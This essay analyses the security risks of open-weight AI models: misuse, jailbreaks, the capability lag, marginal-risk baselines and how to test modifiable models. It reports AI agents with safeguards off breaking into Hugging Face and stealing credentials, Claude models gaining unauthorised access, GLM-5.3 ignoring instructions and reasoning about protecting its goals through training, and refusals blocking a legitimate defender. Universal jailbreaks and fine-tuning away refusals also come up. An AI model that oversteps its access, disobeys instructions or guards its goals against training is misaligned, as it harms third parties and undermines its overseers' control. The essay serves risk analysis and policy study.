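Some of the risk comes from models misbehaving without a malicious user. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answer. In October the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be trying to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve harmful goals.

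Closed models have shown both behaviours too. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Open weights make such behaviour easier to study, because outsiders can read a model's full reasoning and run as many experiments as they can afford without the developer's permission. But when they find a fault, a company that has built a product on GLM-5.3 may never hear about it or install a better version.

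### Misuse, theft and jailbreaks of closed models

Defenders of open weights often reply that closed models are misused too, and the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking do involve a closed model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a spying campaign had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Saxe cites both cases as examples of what criminals could now do in private.

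These cases do not show that closed models are more dangerous. We know about them because Anthropic monitors its customers' accounts, and it banned the accounts involved. Counting published incidents therefore makes monitored models look worse than unmonitored ones.

Monitoring often catches misuse late. The attackers had already broken into some of their targets when Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic has also accused companies of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges on fraudulent accounts. A hacker who needs only a few hundred exchanges has a fair chance of going unnoticed for some time. The advantage of a closed model is therefore smaller than its safeguards suggest.

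Trained refusals in closed models can also fail. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. While such a jailbreak works, it gives the user much of what an open model would provide. But the developer can block it once someone reports it, and users would then have to find another, which they don't need to do with a copy of GLM-5.3 that has already lost its refusals.

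A closed developer can withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut down its two most advanced models. The American government had objected to a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed how serious it was but took the models offline within hours, as SecureWorld's *Alert* describes. But the shutdown also cut off every user at once, including hospitals, programmers and security teams who had done nothing wrong. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations.

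If someone stole a closed model's weights, most of the difference in risk between it and an open model would disappear. No such theft has been confirmed, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a capable spy agency would be unlikely to announce one. A state that stole the weights of Mythos 5 would still have good reason to keep them to itself, while publication gives a model to every criminal group and to people who could never have stolen it. If the thief leaked the weights, as happened with LLaMA, this difference in reach would disappear too.

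All these comparisons assume that the closed developer tries to prevent misuse. A company that keeps its weights private but ignores reports of jailbreaks and does not monitor its accounts offers little more protection than one that publishes them. Its only remaining advantage is that it could add these safeguards later. Skilled attackers with plenty of money gain less from open weights than others do, since they can write their own exploits, open false accounts or perhaps steal a model. The people who gain most have enough skill to run a model on rented machines but not enough to do the work without one or to keep getting past a company that is trying to stop them.

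Some security writers accept that open weights add this risk but oppose trying to prevent it. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments prepare for a time when a model as strong as Mythos 5 runs on hardware that fits on an ordinary desk. That may be the right policy if such models will spread whatever governments do. It would still matter whether they spread this year or next, because some of the organisations that have to prepare are much less ready than others.

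## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Organisations preparing for AI-assisted attacks can use the same models as the attackers. The signatories of the July 2026 letter think wide access makes everyone safer. In the version on Microsoft's site, they write that the history of open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

Every program has flaws. If the code is public, more people examine it, so somebody is more likely to find a given flaw and report it before an attacker uses it. The maintainers then write a repair, called a patch, and everyone who runs the program can install it. Attackers can read the code too, but an attack on that flaw stops working on machines that have the patch.

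### From open code to open weights

Public code doesn't guarantee that anyone able to find its flaws is looking for them. The code of Mozilla's Firefox browser has been public for decades. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. One bug was 20 years old. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* credits the model with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. So hundreds of flaws had survived years of public scrutiny, and a closed model available only to selected defenders helped find them.

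Mozilla is optimistic about defenders' prospects. An attacker could once spend months of expert work looking for one bug that the defenders had missed. If a model can cheaply find every bug a human expert could, the defenders can remove them all, and the attacker's work is wasted. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, but it is strongest if defenders get them before attackers do.

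The signatories also apply the open-source argument to the models themselves, but it is weaker there when a fault needs fixing. Browser users want a patch because they are the likely victims of the fault, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware benefits from the fault that allows it and has every reason to keep the old version.

Flaws in a model are also harder to locate than bugs in software. A programmer can often trace a bug to a few lines, change them and test the result, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and there is usually no single place to correct. Training the model to stop doing one thing may hide the behaviour without removing it, or change other behaviour. The analogy with software works better for faults that harm the user, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because businesses that run the model will want the improved version.

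### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known evidence that defenders need open models comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models, working as agents, began reaching the internet on July 8 through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They were trying to solve the test's exercises and guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. Another uploaded a rigged dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets. Between July 11 and 13, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

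Hugging Face discovered the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading models through their developers' paid interfaces, but the developers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials in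 the records from leaving the company.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports reactions from David Sacks and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. Sacks concluded that American developers should stop restricting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Delangue argued that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but added that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

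The incident shows that safeguards can lock out a legitimate defender when it urgently needs help. It does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because the attack came from closed models inside their developer's laboratory. It also does not show that defenders need the strongest models to be open. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but it was good enough for Hugging Face, which needed a model that would read malicious code without refusing and without sending the data elsewhere.

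A trusted-access scheme, which gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model, could have dealt with the refusals. OpenAI already had one, and added new tiers in April after some security partners complained that its models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 to analyse malware and reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs, while safeguards still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. These permitted uses cover much of what Hugging Face needed, although records full of stolen credentials might still have triggered some refusals.

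OpenAI (2026) said it had brought Hugging Face into the scheme only after the breach. Applying during the attack would probably have been too late. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes waiting a few days for approval under Anthropic's similar programme, and the agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Such a scheme therefore has to enrol likely targets in advance, including companies that don't think of themselves as security firms.

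Trusted access would not have kept the data in-house. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's scheme, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, before either company knew those models were responsible. Hosted access can also be withdrawn. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, security researchers worried that American defenders would lose abilities their adversaries kept. It would be sensible for defenders to have both trusted access to a strong closed model and an open model as a backup. GLM-5.2's performance suggests that the backup could be some months old and still be useful.

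### The capability lag as preparation time

When a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, its developer can give selected defenders access before the public. Those defenders then have time to find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, before an open-weight model reaches the same level. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, calls this interval "preparation time".

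UK AISI estimated the interval in two ways. It first gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. UK AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. On one network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such networks and a model may stall from bad planning rather than a lack of hacking ability.

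Other groups have measured the lag differently. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, based on how long hacking tasks take people. Epoch AI has a general ability index and a cyber index, which Barry used to place GLM-5.3. Mozilla's figure comes from METR's data on long tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it.

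| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
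| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | Open models generally | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Most of these figures are compatible. Open models trail by about three to four and a half months in general ability, and by four to seven in hacking. Raschka's three months is the newest figure, but it measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare for hacking. His two figures differ because one is for Ergo, the best American open model, and the other is for the Chinese one, which attackers can also download.

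The estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile. A lag of six to seven months would put the model, released in August, level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Yet GLM-5.3 almost equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of browser exploits. The most likely explanation is that its abilities are uneven. Axios reports that Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, which would help more on that kind of task than on a broad index. UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern, with a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on long attacks. A browser maker should therefore plan for a lag of about four months, while a company worried about fully automated attacks on its whole network may have longer.

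The lag may not be shrinking everywhere. UK AISI found that it had fallen from a range of six to ten months, where it stood for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

All these estimates give the age of closed models that open models have already matched, so they cannot show how long it will take to match today's best. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag also overstates the preparation time of anyone who has to wait for access. A hospital's software supplier that was not among the selected defenders had no head start from Mythos Preview, except through repairs that others made.

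### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If the two models are about equally good at writing browser exploits, defenders had a head start of between four and five months.

Security Point Break's *Anthropic asked Washington to regulate AI then lost its models* (2026) reports roughly 200 participants by June. They found more than 10,000 flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. The best-documented repairs are in Firefox, where Mozilla made 423 fixes in April, about 14 times its earlier monthly average.

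Mozilla also learned which defences held. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an earlier change to the browser's design that blocked a whole family of attacks, so engineers no longer had to fix each one separately. The models tried attacks of this kind and failed. Such changes may be a better use of preparation time than hunting for individual bugs, because they should also stop some attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

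A patch protects users only after it reaches their machines. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they send users the new version, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* puts the median wait between the published fix and the release at 19 days for Firefox. Few people used to have the skill to turn a patch into an attack that quickly. Mythos Preview did it for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, so keeping code secret is only a partial defence.

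Anyone can now use an open model to try to turn published security fixes into attacks. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this successfully for six Firefox releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. In this case, open-source transparency helped the attacker because the public fixes showed where to look. Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by shipping fixes faster or publishing them later.

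Businesses are slower still, and according to Anthropic they often take many weeks or months to install a fix. A Glasswing participant that got Mythos Preview in early April might find a flaw after six weeks and take four more to fix it. If its customers then took twelve weeks to install the fix, they would be protected from the flaw in early September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A flaw found in June would leave them exposed for longer.

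Z.ai gave defenders a little more time by letting security partners access GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. But even a Firefox fix written on the first day of those two weeks would typically have reached users after the weights were public.

Delangue says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, replies in The Next Web that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's claim holds for a browser maker with automatic updates, which can protect hundreds of millions of people with one repair. But Papadatos is right about hospitals. They may have to test every update against old medical equipment, and a better bug-finding model would not speed up that testing. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also expects getting fixes installed to be the hard part.

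Attackers and defenders can both start using a model the day its weights are published. Axios reported in June that the security company Graphistry had called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model the company would recommend for near-frontier security work, while users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. Publication most helps the defenders and attackers who had no access to Mythos Preview, while defenders already in Glasswing mainly lose their head start.

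Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that advances in open models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to a model like Mythos Preview. This is probably right if the goal is to keep the capability from attackers permanently. But restricting access for a few months let Mozilla make more than a year's worth of repairs in a single month, a substantial benefit even if attackers eventually catch up.

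### Why biology may be different

A defender with early access to a hacking model can search its own software for flaws, fix them and send the same fix to every user. Defending people against a new virus is slower, because each person needs a separate dose of vaccine and developers can't finish a vaccine against a specific virus until they know what the virus is. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei gives Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of slow defence.

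That example is less one-sided than Amodei suggests. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took most of the effort, and AI might shorten some of that work. Wide access to capable models could help, especially for researchers in countries that closed developers neglect. But a pandemic can kill millions of people in a year, so a faster vaccine would reduce the asymmetry but not remove it.

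A stronger objection is that the attacker also has slow physical work to do. In the trial of mid-2025 models, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. Governments can make the physical work harder without restricting any model, for example by requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers. This objection would be weaker if models became good at guiding people through laboratory work, or if the attacker were already a trained biologist.

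Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses would help even against pathogens that nobody has identified. In that respect they resemble Mozilla's design changes more than its individual bug fixes. But they require buildings, factories and public money, and most countries could not put them in place within the four to seven months that defenders seem to have in cybersecurity. If defenders have about as long in biology, governments would have to start well before anyone found that a closed model could help someone make a weapon.

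## Added risk compared with what?

An attacker who downloads a new model may already have one that is nearly as good, and so may the people defending against the attack. To work out a release's marginal risk, one therefore has to estimate how much harm would happen without it:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the model − expected harm if it does not*

A model's marginal risk is the expected harm with the model released minus the expected harm without it, in a world that already contains search engines, hacking tools and other models. For a single kind of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage from each success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, 3.7% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $37 million a year.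 If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $40 million, and the model's marginal risk is $3 million a year.

The model may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rise to 1,500, the expected harm becomes $60 million and the marginal risk $23 million. But defenders may use the model to lower the success rate, so marginal risk can be negative.

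*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a percentage can mislead. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but the paper's conclusion in one of its two case studies was unfavourable to open models. The table summarises both cases.

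| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
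| 3. List existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models | Many real cases; fine-tuned models let non-experts depict a chosen person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use models too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
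| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already published |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The 2024 "low" verdict on software flaws is out of date. Its main assumption, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, became much weaker in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Anyone who cites the verdict should go through the steps again.

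Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattack (Seger and colleagues, 2023), disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of added risk. The biological weapons study showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic, but much of that information was already on the internet. Because of these gaps, the studies could not, on their own, show whether open models had added risk, though the gaps do not make the studies wrong.

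A model's added risk can depend heavily on who the attacker is, since a spy agency gains less from a model than a small gang does. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

The procedure's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also works better for misuse than for loss of control. People broke into computers before language models existed, so past attacks can serve as a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating each part of a misuse scenario first without AI, using historical rates and past cases, and then with AI. There is no comparable history for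 a model that escapes its developer's control.

### One release, three baselines

The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is whatever the new model is compared with. Suppose the hypothetical model gives criminals a 4% chance of success, and a regulator lets each release add no more than 0.3 percentage points.

| What criminals have without the new model | Chance of success without it | Points added by the release | Allowed? |
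|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary hacking tools | 1% | 3 | No |
| A closed model whose safeguards fail one time in ten | 1.7% | 2.3 | No |
| A closed model whose safeguards fail half the time | 4.5% | None | Yes |
| The best existing open model | 3.7% | 0.3 | Yes |

**Web search** is the usual comparison in experiments with human volunteers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of biological and cyber risks typically compare a model's help, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find online. This comparison attributes all the help AI adds beyond web search to the new release, including help that earlier models already provided.

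If the baseline is **existing open models**, the same release looks ten times safer. This comparison is closest to the formula, because those models will still be available if the developer withholds the new one.

**Closed models** are the hardest baseline to use because their safeguards matter as much as their ability. The closed model in the table would give criminals an 8% chance of success if it always cooperated, twice as high as the new open model. If its safeguards stop them nine times out of ten, and they then turn to web search, which gives them a 1% chance, their overall chance is 1.7% (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1%). If the safeguards fail half the time, it is 4.5%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and recommend checking how well its safeguards work.

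The open model may still add risk even if it scores lower on tests than the closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the size of the difference in risk between open and closed models as still unclear.

Real attackers can combine these options. If the criminals tried the closed model first, got past its safeguards one time in ten and otherwise used the best open model, the new release would add 0.27 points. That figure is the best estimate of what this release would change today. But a government deciding whether AI has made the country too easy to attack would want the comparison with web search. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and offering the model as a hosted service should compare those two options.

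Claims about added risk cause confusion when readers assume a different baseline from the one used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline was the world before modern AI or the world including the riskiest models already available. Using different baselines, one company could honestly report a large added risk and another a negligible one for the same model.

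### How small additions accumulate

Suppose the existing open models in the example are nine earlier releases, each of which raised the criminals' chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. The regulator's rule allowed each of them, and it also allows the tenth. Together, the ten releases raise the chance from 1% to 4%. With 1,000 attempts a year, successful break-ins rise from 10 to 40, though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only three.

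A rule that allows a percentage increase is worse in the long run. If each release may raise the chance of success by 15% of its current level, ten releases take it from 1% to about 4%, as they do under the rule of 0.3 points. After twenty releases, it is about 16%, compared with 7% under the 0.3-point rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of this kind of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. It calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

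In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, accepts this too. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

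GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out between June and August 2026, and at that pace ten releases would take less than a year. But risk does not have to rise with each release. A tenth model that is no better than the ninth may add almost nothing, and defenders can fix flaws between releases. The invented example leaves out such fixes, so it shows how a rule can fail but doesn't measure how quickly real risk is rising.

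### Limiting the total

One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date. If the regulator always compared models with the technology of 2023, when the chance of success was 1%, and allowed a total increase of one percentage point, the first three releases would pass. The fourth would raise the chance to 2.2% and fail. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline in its initial risk assessments, before taking safeguards into account, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

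The Forum objects that a fixed baseline puts careful developers at a disadvantage if others carry on with weaker precautions, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. The baseline may also become harder to measure. Researchers can still recruit volunteers and forbid them to use AI, but as people come to rely on it, such volunteers will be a poorer guide to how people managed in 2023.

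*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests giving a developer a cumulative risk budget, which it could divide among abilities such as coding and biology. That would limit one company's total, but risk usually accumulates across several companies, so they would have to share a budget. A shared budget of one point would cover three releases at 0.3 points each, and somebody would have to decide which companies could make them. Allowing the first applicants to release would encourage companies to rush, and selling the right to release would favour the richest.

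An absolute ceiling limits total risk, whatever its source. If the ceiling were a 2% chance that the criminals succeed, defences that halved their chances would allow more capable models. Tse and colleagues include this idea in their framework, where the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how well a society can withstand an attack.

The level of risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, so there are few past cases from which to estimate their probability. An experiment can at least compare people with and without a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

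A ceiling on each company's risk can still leave the total risk high, because risk accumulates over time and across companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging compliance. The proposal covers frontier development in general, not just open weights. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would incur about an 11% risk of catastrophe. For five such companies, the combined risk would be about 45% if their risks were independent.

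Once the total risk has passed the limit, refusing the next release cannot lower it. If existing open models already give criminals a 3.7% chance, the chance will stay at that level until defences improve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting the added risk against both baselines would be an easy first step. It would let a regulator see that a release adds 0.3 points to today's risk and that AI has added three points in all, without first having to choose which figure to base the decision on.

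### Why compare at all?

Some critics would abandon marginal risk altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless with viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. It argues that the laboratory's conduct would not be acceptable even if other laboratories were equally careless.

The analogy works for harms that each actor can cause separately. If two laboratories each run a 1% risk of a leak, the combined risk is almost 2%. The second laboratory's marginal risk is therefore nearly as large as the first's, and anyone who calculated it correctly would condemn both. Publishing a model is different if criminals can already get an equally good one, because the same criminals would carry out the same attacks either way.

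Without any comparison, it is hard to see how a useful technology could pass a safety test. Chemistry textbooks, search engines and ordinary programming tools all help some criminals, so a rule against adding to anyone's ability to do harm would forbid them. Under a rule based only on what a model can explain, a fact from Wikipedia would count as a dangerous capability. Other industries also make comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

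If attackers already have an equally capable model, withholding a new one deprives the public of a cheaper or more adaptable model without making anyone safer. This is the strongest argument for using existing open models as the baseline. OpenAI used such a baseline when it compared its gpt-oss models with other open models before publishing them in 2025.

But it applies only if the models are interchangeable. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this requires that attackers know about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. Test scores also don't measure what hardware a model needs. A model that matches GLM-5.3 but runs on a laptop would add risk, because it would reach people who cannot or will not rent data-centre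 machines.

Accidents are different because a new model can add risk even if it is only as capable as an existing one. If a model gives bad medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms people who would not have used the first.

A developer also has to establish that the rival model is as capable as the developer believes and that its safeguards are no better. Williams and colleagues think companies often lack the information to do this. The problem is smaller when the rival has published its weights, since anyone with enough hardware can test the model.

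### When one release lowers the bar for everyone

Suppose the best open model gives criminals a 1% chance of success, and several companies have each trained one that would give them 4%. Under the rule limiting added risk to 0.3 points, none may publish. If one company publishes anyway, the baseline rises to 4%. The others' models then add no risk over the baseline, so they may be published too. The companies that obeyed the rule reach the market later and lose customers as a result.

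Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could consider loosening them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

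OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, with conditions meant to prevent such a race. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the other model lacked comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition slows the decline, but it is a weak limit when the other model has open weights and users can remove its refusals, because almost any monitored service would be more protective.

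The problem is clearest in Meta's framework, where a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without it. Read literally, this means that if two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model reaches the threshold, because the other could be used instead.

Courts have faced this kind of reasoning before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. *marginal risk is bs* gives a more extreme example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Two of them together create a 96% risk, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, although it is as reckless as the others.

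Predictions about competitors make the incentive stronger. A developer may argue that someone else will publish an equal model in four months, so its own release adds only four months of risk. That may be true, and the capability lag makes it reasonable to estimate that interval. But if every developer reasons this way, each will publish because it expects the others to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect each other to.

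A regulator could remove the reward by leaving untested releases out of the baseline. Careful companies would then have to hold back their models even after a careless one had published its own. This would deter further careless releases only if the regulator could also punish the company responsible, which it may be unable to do if that company is abroad. Otherwise, the policy would keep safer developers out of the market while criminals went on using the untested model.

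## How can a model be tested when anyone can change it afterwards?

Comparing a new model with the ones attackers already have requires measuring how much the new one could help them. Testing the version the developer plans to publish is not enough, because an attacker can change it before using it.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss, published in August 2025, show how differently a released model and a modified copy can score. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it scored above the roughly 20% they estimated for human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results and notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated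 harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

### What an adequate test covers

Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test of the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 for this reason. With open weights, outside testers can remove the refusals themselves.

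Testing also needs to show what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, in which someone trains it to be better at a harmful task. Removing refusals takes few resources, as Anthropic showed with GLM-5.3. Adding skill takes suitable training material, expertise and much more computing power, so fewer attackers could manage it, but one may be enough. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can reach many users once somebody shares it.

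Attackers will also give the model tools. A model that can search the web, run programs and keep track of a long job can do more than the same model answering questions in a chat window. Testers therefore have to connect the model to good agent software, which lets it carry out a task in many steps. They also have to let it retry as often as an attacker could.

The safeguards need a separate test that measures how much time, data and money it takes to remove them, because enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Tse and colleagues warn that even honest users can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may lose protections it meant to keep. A comparison of leading developers, the Future of Life Institute's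 *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the weights of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1.

The remaining category is behaviour nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging work or acting differently during a test. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is a fair reason not to hold open models to a stricter standard on behaviour, but the test is still worth running because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded if a fault turns up later.

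### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

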